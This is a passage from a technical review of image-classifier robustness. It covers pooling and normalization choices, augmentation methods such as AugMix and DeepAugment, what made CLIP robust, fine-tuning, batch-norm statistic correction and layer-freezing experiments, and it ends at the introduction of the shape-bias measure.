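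### Average or max pooling

Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling in ResNet-50's stem with average pooling or with nearest-neighbour pooling, which always keeps the value at one fixed position. The table gives test accuracy under noise, averaged over five seeds.

| Images | Max (%) | Nearest-neighbour (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| General objects | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
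| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling also beat max pooling on all five datasets in two other ResNets, although several of the smallest gains were within the variation between seeds. In those two networks, it raised or lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that a single part affects robustness, because each comparison changes only the pooling and the result holds across datasets and depths.

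A plausible theoretical reason is that max pooling leaves a larger error from noise than averaging does. In a flat region where all $m$ values in a window should be equal, averaging leaves a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. Max pooling picks the value that noise has raised most, so its output is too high on average. For a 3×3 window, the bias is $1.49\sigma$ and the mean squared error is $2.56\sigma^2$, 23 times the error from averaging.

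Two details suggest that this calculation exaggerates the difference. It assumes independent noise within the window, but the stem's 7×7 kernels overlap, so neighbouring values share much of their noise. The theory also predicts that nearest-neighbour pooling, with an error of $\sigma^2$, will do better than max pooling in a flat region, but in the experiments it did worse on three of the five collections. Max pooling probably preserves useful features that a fixed position can miss.

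### CLIP's input normalization

Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation $s$. The label-trained transformers in the comparison use $s=0.5$, while CLIP uses values between 0.26 and 0.28. Pixel noise is therefore up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. If the rest of the network can stretch a change by at most a factor $L$, then for the whole system $F$

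$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\|_2\le\frac{L}{s_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|_2$$

where $\eta$ is the noise and $s_{\min}$ the smallest of the three colours' standard deviations. Kim and colleagues use this bound to explain CLIP's weakness. However, a smaller $s$ magnifies the picture as much as the noise, and the first layer could undo the magnification by having smaller weights. The factor of 1.91 compares two networks only if they have the same $L$.

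Kim and colleagues found better evidence by fine-tuning six CLIP models on the pet photographs. Switching to $s=0.5$ and the matching means raised test accuracy under noise by 6.5 to 21.6 points. A third set of constants, with $s$ as low as 0.224, gave lower accuracy than CLIP's own for all six models. The choice of constants affects how robust these models are after fine-tuning.

The change of constants explains only part of the difference between the CLIP models and other transformers. With the new constants, the six CLIP models had 75.6% to 87.2% accuracy under noise, while a ViT-B pretrained with labels on ImageNet had 89.2%. Switching that ViT-B from CLIP's constants to $s=0.5$ changed its accuracy by only one point. The new constants also halve the contrast of the inputs to CLIP's pretrained weights at the start of fine-tuning, so some of the effect may come from how training then proceeds.

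### State-space models and other forms of attention

Newer architectures replace self-attention with a cheaper way of combining distant patches. A state-space model reads patches one after another and keeps a running summary $h_t$:

$$h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B x_t,\qquad y_t=C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $\bar A$ determines how much of the old summary remains, $\bar B$ determines how the new patch is added to it, and $C$ determines how the model computes the output from the summary. Both $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ depend on a step size $\Delta$. VMamba, a vision model of this kind, scans the image in four directions and computes $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ from the input, so it can treat different patches differently.

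*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) reports an ImageNet-C score of 40.0 for the smallest VMamba and 45.9 for the smallest Swin (lower is better). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) also tests ConvNeXt. With errors divided by ResNet-50's, the smallest VMamba scored 65.1, ConvNeXt 67.6 and Swin 77.9. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, therefore has most of VMamba's apparent advantage over transformers.

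The ranking changed when Malik and colleagues deleted random 16×16 patches. With 90% of the patches deleted, the largest Swin they tested classified 53.5% of 5,000 images correctly, compared with 41.6% for the largest VMamba and 33.7% for the largest ConvNeXt. All these results come from pretrained networks that differ in many parts, so they don't show how much the state-space operation contributes.

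Du and colleagues also found that $B$ and $C$ account for most of VMamba's vulnerability to white-box attacks, while $\Delta$ has a protective effect. The gradient of $A$ was difficult to estimate during the attacks, which may be a sign of gradient masking. Under a weak five-step PGD attack with a limit of 1/255, the smallest VMamba had 28.3% accuracy and the smallest Swin 7.3%. When Malik and colleagues used 20 steps and a limit of 8/255, the accuracy of almost every network fell close to zero.

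*Your Attention Matters* (2025) comes closer to an ablation of attention itself by testing five versions in the same vision transformer. In ordinary softmax attention, the weights each patch gives to the others add up to 1. Doubly stochastic attention also makes the weights each patch receives add up to 1, so no patch can dominate. Softmax attention often had high absolute accuracy but lost more accuracy under corruption, so the smaller loss doesn't by itself make doubly stochastic attention the better choice for noisy images.

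Surveys of pretrained networks still tend to find transformers more robust. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that three networks with attention clustered above the convolutional ones in robustness, and that parameter count did not predict robustness. It attributes the difference to the attention networks' greater use of robust, low-frequency features. The controlled experiments suggest that the stem could produce at least some of this difference.

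### Effects that recur across studies

The evidence that the stem affects robustness is the most consistent. In experiments by three groups, changing it improved robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions, $\ell_2$ attacks and Gaussian noise, but the change that helped was not always the same. Using 4×4 patches greatly improved $\ell_2$ robustness in the steps leading to ConvNeXt, but raised ImageNet-C error in three of the four networks that Wang and colleagues built. A designer worried about corruptions would want larger patches, and can expect slightly lower clean accuracy unless other changes compensate.

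GELU improved $\ell_\infty$ robustness after adversarial training in both studies that isolated it, by 9.1 points in one and 1.5 in the other. The larger gain came with longer training, and the smaller one grew to 6 points when the network also had a patch stem. There is no similar evidence that GELU helps against ordinary corruptions.

Using fewer activation and normalization layers had mixed results. It helped most of the networks on ImageNet-C, provided the remaining activation was in the right place, but lowered $\ell_\infty$ robustness in the ConvNeXt steps. Inverted blocks lowered error on ImageNet-C but reduced robust accuracy under both attacks. Average pooling had consistent results across three ResNets, but these come from one group and cover one kind of noise.

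A network does not need self-attention to match DeiT-small's robustness to corruptions. Self-attention may still help with ImageNet-A or unfamiliar attacks, where the redesigned convolutional networks did worse. Testing that would require replacing attention in DeiT-small without changing its stem, MLPs, normalization or training recipe.

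## How much robustness comes from training data and augmentation?

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, they compared ResNet-50 networks with almost the same architecture. The networks' mCEs ranged from 53.6 to 94.0. Most of this range comes from training, where the augmentation, the images and the objective can change while the architecture stays fixed.

### How AugMix works

Networks tend to memorise the particular alterations they train on, so augmentation needs variety. But a long chain of random alterations soon makes an image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, get around this by averaging several altered copies with the original. For each image $x$, the program makes three copies and applies one to three random operations to each, such as a rotation or a shift. It then mixes them:

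$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The operations do not include noise, blur, brightness or contrast, which would overlap with ImageNet-C.

The second half of the method is a consistency loss. At each training step, the network sees the original and two AugMix versions and gives class probabilities $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose average is $M$. Training minimises

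$$L(p,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "van" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both altered versions. The average is 0.7 and the penalty is $0.054\lambda$. With 0.9 on all three, it would be zero.

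An ablation on CIFAR-10-C separates the ingredients. With ordinary training, a Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9%.

| Training | Error without consistency loss (%) | Error with consistency loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random operations, no mixing | 17.0 | 14.7 |
| Random operations and mixing | 13.1 | 11.2 |

Random operations alone give 9.9 points of the 15.7-point gain. Mixing adds 3.9 points on its own and the consistency loss adds 2.3. Together they add 5.8, close to the sum of 6.2, so the two barely interact.

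On ImageNet, the random operations account for a smaller share of the gain. They lowered ResNet-50's mCE only from 80.6 to 76.1, while full AugMix lowered it to 68.4 and also reduced clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Some of AugMix's improvement may be due to longer training, because its network trained for 180 epochs rather than the standard 90.

### How DeepAugment works

DeepAugment, from Hendrycks and colleagues, alters each training image by passing it through an image-to-image network while zeroing, negating or transposing some of that network's weights and distorting its activations. The output is usually recognisable but has strange colours and textures. Two such networks, one built for compression and one for enlarging images, each produce a distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies plus the originals.

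The compression network alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 67.0, the enlarging network alone lowered it to 64.0, and the two together lowered it to 60.4. An untrained distorting network with random weights worked about as well on ImageNet-R, with an error of 57.6% against 57.8% for the two trained networks, so the benefit probably comes from the variety of the distortions rather than from anything the networks learned.

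### Where the gains carry over

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on four test sets. Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 blurry Flickr photos.

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 3.5 |
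| Both | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 3.9 |

The gains carry over to real blur but are smaller there. The two methods together lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, and the error on real blur by 7 points. They also helped with renditions, which neither method imitates directly. Taori and colleagues credit the combination with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, so better clean accuracy does not explain the gain. The improvement on ImageNet-A is under two points.

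Augmentation helped least when content or viewpoint changed. On shopfronts in France, AugMix lowered the error from 56.7% to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. DeepFashion Remixed tests clothing recognition when the size, viewpoint, zoom or visible part of a garment changes. AugMix raised average precision under these shifts from 55.1 to 57.3, but the score on images similar to the training data rose slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4.

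A robustness gain can also be limited to one family of corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on blurred images improved accuracy on blur, and fine-tuning on noisy images improved accuracy on noise, but neither helped with the other. This fits the earlier evidence that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it.

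AugMix and DeepAugment now serve mainly as baselines. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) still compares against both, and Yang and colleagues list successors that mix styles, spatial distortions or frequencies. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the lowest published mCE for a ResNet-50 with augmentation alone is 57.5, from PRIME. RoHL, which they class as a learning strategy, has 47.9. These figures come from separate papers, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

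### What made CLIP robust?

The first CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. CLIP differed from those models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of its smaller drop in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. These were the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive objective, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes other pairs apart.

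To isolate the effect of captions, researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained the same ResNet-50 on these images, either with the captions and CLIP's objective or with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained network was much less accurate on ImageNet (31.5% against 48.7%), but on most of the shifted sets both kinds of network lay near the same trend relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy without adding effective robustness.

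In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos on which CLIP becomes more robust than ImageNet models. Instead of CLIP, they trained SimCLR, which learns from images alone by matching two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photos whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name.

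| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Both networks kept about 53% of their accuracy, and their effective robustness was similar.

Fang and colleagues ruled out the other possible causes with less work, leaving the kind of images as the remaining candidate. In over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet without text gave little or no effective robustness. To rule out the number of images, they rely on earlier experiments in which training on a random subset of a dataset moved a network along the trend but not off it.

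The evidence against captions as the cause of robustness is strong because the images were identical, but the evidence against quantity is weaker because it covers only smaller samples from the same source. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that effective robustness increased with dataset size, as well as with diversity and example difficulty. It is also unclear whether YFCC is "more diverse", since Shi and colleagues reversed the ranking by changing the reference set. The LAION-Natural experiments suggest that robustness to drawings and paintings comes more specifically from the renditions in CLIP's training data.

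### How much pre-training data does it take?

Even a small amount of pre-training data can improve robustness. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) summarises work by Ramanujan and colleagues in which pre-training on 25,000 images noticeably improved robustness after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning set was six times as large.

More training data doesn't always improve robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet. This lowered the model's mCE from 76.7 to 65.8, but its ImageNet-R error by only 1.1 points. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the medium-sized ViT-B was most robust to corruptions after pre-training on the largest collection, which includes two billion LAION images. The larger ViT-L did best with a collection based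 on 400 million images.

How a network uses the data also matters. Wang and colleagues compare two versions of BiT-50, a variant of ResNet-50. The version pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned has an mCE of 70.6. The version trained to imitate a larger network, which had learned from ImageNet-21k, has an mCE of 52.8. This second version's clean accuracy is also 9 points higher, so only part of the difference in mCE is due to robustness in the narrower sense.

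### What does fine-tuning do to robustness?

CLIP can classify images without ImageNet training by comparing them with the class names, which is known as zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning usually makes it more accurate on ImageNet but may reduce its extra robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found that models pre-trained on large datasets had effective robustness during fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged.

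One remedy is to average the weights of the two models. If $\theta_0$ are the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the combined network uses

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that this improved accuracy under shift by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model and by 4 to 6 over earlier fine-tuning methods, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at least as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. It costs nothing at test time, because the result is still a single network.

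*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a newer comparison, seems to show the opposite. It tested seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of image, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, had the lowest score on unfamiliar kinds of image (61%), and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). Both findings can be true. Scores of this size can't be effective robustness, so they also rise when a network learns the task better. And a network pre-trained mostly on photographs may gain more from fine-tuning on infographics than on more photographs. In the same study, models fine-tuned on photographs scored 64% and those fine-tuned on infographics scored 73%.

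### Does the training objective matter?

CLIP learns from captioned images, while DINO learns from images alone by training a network to give consistent outputs for different views of the same picture. The published models are hard to compare because CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained both from scratch with the same ViT-B/16 architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs each, then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features.

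| Test set | CLIP accuracy (%) | DINO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photos) | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |

On ImageNetV2, each network kept 81% of its ImageNet accuracy. DINO lost slightly less on the new CIFAR photos. The captions made a large difference only to fine distinctions, such as those between car models. Together with the experiments of Fang and colleagues, these results are good evidence that the training objective has little effect on robustness to new photographs of familiar things. The study did not test how the objective affects robustness to noise, blur or drawings.

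Liu and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the official models, and both lost 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The original CLIP models lost 6 points with zero-shot classification, so fitting even a linear classifier to ImageNet may remove much of CLIP's advantage on this test.

### Current foundation models

Foundation models are large pre-trained networks that serve many tasks. *DINOv3* compares several by linear probing on ImageNet. PE (Perception Encoder), SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learned from images paired with text, while the others learned from images alone. All columns except the last give accuracy in percent.

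| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |

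Neither training with text nor training without it consistently produces more robust models. DINOv3 leads on ImageNet-C, while PE leads on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The differences within each group are larger than those between these two leaders. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have seven billion weights and learned without text, but their ImageNet-R scores differ by 15.5 points. DINOv3 trained on carefully selected web images and ImageNet's own training images, while Web-DINO scaled up without such selection. Their training methods also differ, so this comparison can't show how much the selection contributed.

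DINOv3 does well in object detection too. On COCO-O, which shows COCO's object classes under six kinds of shift, a detector built on the frozen network has an average precision of 66.4. The best fine-tuned competitor has 64.0, although the two are almost level on ordinary COCO images (65.6 and 65.3). The published effective robustness is 36.8 for DINOv3 and 34.7 for the competitor. These numbers match the COCO-O score minus 45% of the COCO score, a much cruder baseline than a trend fitted to many models. DINOv3 is several times larger than its competitors, so its lead doesn't show that freezing a network makes it more robust.

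### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training has the largest effect of any objective here, and it mostly harms performance on ordinary images. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 46.2% and its mCE from 76.7 to 94.0. Corruption error rose for 13 of the 15 corruptions, most of all for fog (from 66 to 118), and fell only for glass blur and pixelation. The network was trained with a method designed to make adversarial training fast, so these results may overstate the harm.

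Newer results show the same trend. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that standard adversarial training on ImageNet worsened clean error by 54% and robustness to corruptions by 23%, relative to ordinary training. An improved version reduced these figures to 28% and 14% and resisted attacks better. More data might reduce them further, but the public leaderboard is not enough to tell, because 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's compilation used no extra training data.

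Adversarial training does not always harm robustness. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues found that it lowered the average error of four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 27.2%, though it tripled their error on clean images. AugMix lowered the corruption error to 12.5% with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network, which also removes noise from its internal features, was 5.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart.

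### The effects side by side

Hendrycks and colleagues tested augmentation, extra data and adversarial training on the same sets, so the effect sizes are comparable. The table shows the change from ordinary training. Negative numbers are improvements except in the last column.

| Network | Change in training | Clean error (points) | mCE | ImageNet-R error (points) | ImageNet-A accuracy (points) |
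|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AugMix and DeepAugment | +0.3 | −23.1 | −10.7 | +1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k pre-training | −1.5 | −10.9 | −1.1 | +9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | +22.3 | +17.3 | +4.7 | −0.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | AugMix and DeepAugment | −0.6 | −22.2 | −9.6 | +1.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | A billion Instagram images | −2.9 | −15.0 | −33.3 | +35.2 |

Augmentation improved robustness to corruptions more than training on a thousand times as much labelled data did. For renditions and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, training on Instagram images helped far more than augmentation, although Instagram contains many renditions. Someone choosing a network for the motorway camera would start with one trained with augmentation if the worry is noise and blur, and with one trained on more varied footage if the worry is unfamiliar vehicles.

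Augmentation also appears to have a larger effect than changes in architecture. Mintun and colleagues found that AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered ResNet-50's plain error on ImageNet-C by 17 points. A stem with 16×16 patches lowered the error of four other convolutional networks by about 5 points, but those networks already used a strong augmentation recipe in training, which left less for a new stem to improve.

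## Which layers and internal properties carry robustness?

Comparing trained networks shows that augmentation and extra data improve robustness, but not where in the network the improvement occurs. To find out, some researchers delete, freeze or recalibrate particular layers. Others measure a property of the whole network, such as its reliance on shape or fine detail, and check whether more robust networks have more of it. The layer experiments give fairly good evidence that the earliest layers matter for robustness to corruptions. None of the proposed properties predicts robustness on every test.

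### Deleting layers and blocking attention

In lesion experiments, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that a trained vision transformer can lose almost any single block except the first with little harm. They also deleted several blocks at once, trying 25 random choices for each number of blocks. Larger transformers tolerated more deletions, but those pre-trained on larger datasets tolerated fewer, perhaps because they make fuller use of their layers.

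Many blocks seem redundant, and comparing the network's internal vectors after each block helps explain why. In the later blocks, the patch vectors hardly changed from one block to the next. The class token, which the classifier reads, changed slowly at first and quickly near the end. The later blocks therefore mainly gather information into the class token.

Blocking attention between patches at test time had little effect in the last few blocks but greatly reduced accuracy in the first few. When each patch could attend only to nearby patches, accuracy fell gradually, and in most cases much less than when the same number of randomly chosen connections was blocked.

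All these lesions were scored on clean images, so they show which layers the network needs for ordinary classification. A block that is redundant on clear photographs might still matter in fog. Pre-training on more data reduced tolerance of deletions but improved robustness to corruptions, so tolerance of deletions is a poor guide to that robustness.

### Recalculating batch-normalization statistics

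At test time, batch normalization rescales each feature map with a mean and standard deviation stored during training. Fog changes the features' typical values, so the stored statistics no longer fit and later layers receive values outside their usual range.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated these statistics on the corrupted test images, without using labels or changing any weights. A few images give unreliable estimates, so they mixed the training statistics (subscript $s$) with those of $n$ test images (subscript $t$):

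$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

The number $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics keep. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 2 on the training images and 0.5 on eight foggy ones. With $N=16$, the new mean is $(16\times2+8\times0.5)/24=1.5$.

| Corrupted images used for the statistics | ResNet-50 mCE |
|---|---|
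| None | 76.7 |
| 1 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 65.0 |
| All 50,000 | 62.2 |

The full correction lowers the mCE by 14.5 points, nearly as much as training with DeepAugment. It also helps networks that already use augmentation, lowering the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4. All 25 networks from a standard library improved, typically by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that the same correction works.

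Because only the statistics changed, this is strong evidence that unsuitable statistics cause many of ResNet-50's errors. The useful features must still be present in many corrupted images, or rescaling those features would not help. The mismatch in statistics was largest in some early and late downsampling layers.

Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image separately, and another with no normalization layers. The two networks had mCEs of 72.4 and 72.0, better than the uncorrected network but much worse than the corrected one, so batch normalization itself is not the main problem. Without batch normalization, a network's features probably shift in a similar way, but it has no stored statistics that are easy to replace.

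The correction relies on the images in a batch having the same kind of damage. When Schneider and colleagues mixed ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together, the correction lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 3.9 points. The photographs in ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A have no common distortion to correct. The correction did not help on ImageNetV2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%.

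Pre-training can also remove the correction's benefit. The correction improved the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. It made almost no difference when the same network was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 to 51.6), and it worsened the mCE of a larger version from 45.7 to 47.3. The varied training images may already have made the feature statistics less sensitive to corruption.

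The method suits a motorway camera in hours of fog, but the camera's frames contain mostly road and vehicles, while the test batches in these experiments contain many classes. New statistics computed from the camera's frames would reflect this narrower mix as well as the fog, so keeping some weight on the training statistics would be safer. Scores obtained with this method also need a separate column in any comparison, because an ordinary ImageNet-C test evaluates each image on its own.

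### Probing the layers during training

A linear probe measures how much useful information a layer provides. Researchers cut the network after that layer, train a linear classifier on its output and compare accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for several versions of ResNet-50 in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. Compared with ordinary training, AugMix, MixUp and a modern training recipe all narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy after layers 40 and 49, but barely changed it after layers 1 and 10.

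This suggests that augmentation mainly improves the deeper layers. But a linear classifier using the first layer's features probably has low accuracy even on clean images, which leaves little room for its gap to change.

Yang and colleagues then followed a ResNet-18 through training. At each stage, they compared the features of clean images with those of corrupted copies, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of features, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, the linear form of this measure is

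$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of features relate the images to one another in the same way.

In the stem and the first group of blocks, the similarity between clean and corrupted features peaked early in training and then declined, more steeply for severe corruptions. In deeper layers, it fluctuated without a clear decline. The estimated information shared by the two sets of features also fell in the early layers. Yang and colleagues call this early-layer decline "robustness fading".

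Stable features are not necessarily useful, so they also tested how the early layers affect the rest of the network. They took the early layers from different epochs, froze them and retrained the remaining layers. The loss changed more sharply in response to input changes when the frozen layers came from later epochs than when they came from the start of training.

### Freezing or resetting the early layers

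Yang and colleagues based two training methods on this finding. The first freezes the early layers after a few epochs and keeps training the rest. The second trains the whole network for longer, resets the early layers to an earlier saved state and then lets them change only very slowly. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 |
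| Early layers frozen | 42.5 |
| Early layers reset | 43.1 |
| Early layers reset, with stronger augmentation | 46.5 |

These experiments show that limiting how the early layers train can improve robustness to corruptions. They give weaker support to the idea that the layers first learn something robust and then lose it. In an ablation on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers of ResNet-18 at different times between epoch 0 and epoch 40. Freezing at any of these times worked better than ordinary training, and earlier freezing worked slightly better than later freezing. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random initial weights, so training the early layers may be harmful even when they have no learned robustness to lose.

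The gain also comes with drawbacks. The next table shows results for ResNet-50 on full ImageNet with five common training methods. Each cell gives the value without freezing, then with freezing.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1 → 76.2 | 71.7 → 70.8 | 74.0 → 73.6 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4 → 74.3 | 73.2 → 70.6 | 76.9 → 78.6 |
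| CutMix | 76.9 → 74.3 | 76.9 → 73.4 | 76.4 → 76.9 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 → 74.5 | 75.2 → 72.7 | 77.1 → 77.7 |
| Dropout | 76.3 → 73.9 | 76.4 → 73.0 | 78.6 → 77.7 |

Freezing improved performance on ImageNet-C in every case but lowered clean accuracy by more than two points in four of the five networks. Three of the networks got worse on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. The early layers may therefore have become less sensitive to particular kinds of damage, such as noise, rather than more robust in general.

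Results on real weather are also modest. The method raised the score of the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ from 36.2 to 39.9 on artificially corrupted street scenes, but only from 42.4 to 42.5 on ACDC's real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A second network, GCNet, gained 3.1 points on the artificial corruptions and 0.7 on the real scenes.

### Robust pathways

The same research group studied individual filters in *Suppress and Diversify*. Yang and colleagues define a pathway $P$ as everything the network computes between the image and one feature map. Its sensitivity to a corruption $h$ is the change in the feature map divided by the change in the image, averaged over images:

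$$\bar D(P,h)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\|P(x')-P(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}\right],\qquad x'=h(x)$$

A pathway counts as robust if this value is below a chosen threshold. In a trained ResNet-18, deeper layers had a smaller share of feature maps below the threshold. This shows how a disturbance grows through the network, but not which layer causes the final error.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues ranked the stem's channels by sensitivity and set either the more sensitive or the less sensitive half to zero. They then trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Keeping the less sensitive half gave a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy, in the full network and at every intermediate depth they tested. The gap was smaller for all 15 corruptions. But a smaller gap can also reflect lower clean accuracy.

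They also applied their full method, which keeps the stable filters and replaces the others with altered copies, at five depths in ResNet-18. Ordinary training gave 32.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Where the method acts | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 (the stem) | 68.6 | 34.8 |
| Depth 3 | 69.1 | 33.2 |
| Depth 5 | 68.6 | 33.0 |
| Depth 7 | 67.7 | 32.1 |
| Depth 9 | 66.5 | 30.6 |

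The method clearly helped only at the stem and made results worse in the deepest layers. The random seed could explain differences of a few tenths of a point, but the overall decline is much larger.

It is less clear that the method works by multiplying robust pathways. In another ablation, flipping, transposing and shuffling the copied filters gave 35.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, while adding random noise to their weights gave 35.3% or 35.5%, so the choice of alteration seems unimportant. The gain also doesn't seem to come from freezing the new stem, which the method does by default, since versions that let the stem keep learning scored about the same (34.3% to 35.0%).

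On ResNet-50, the method reached 42.7%, between the results for freezing and resetting the early layers. All three interventions had nearly the same effect, so we can be more confident that the early layers affect robustness to ImageNet-C than we can be about what they need to contain.

### The cue-conflict test for shape bias

A well-known explanation for poor robustness is that networks recognise texture instead of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. For one image of a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no cat was among its top three answers.

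Shape bias counts only the images on which the network chooses one of the two correct classes:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

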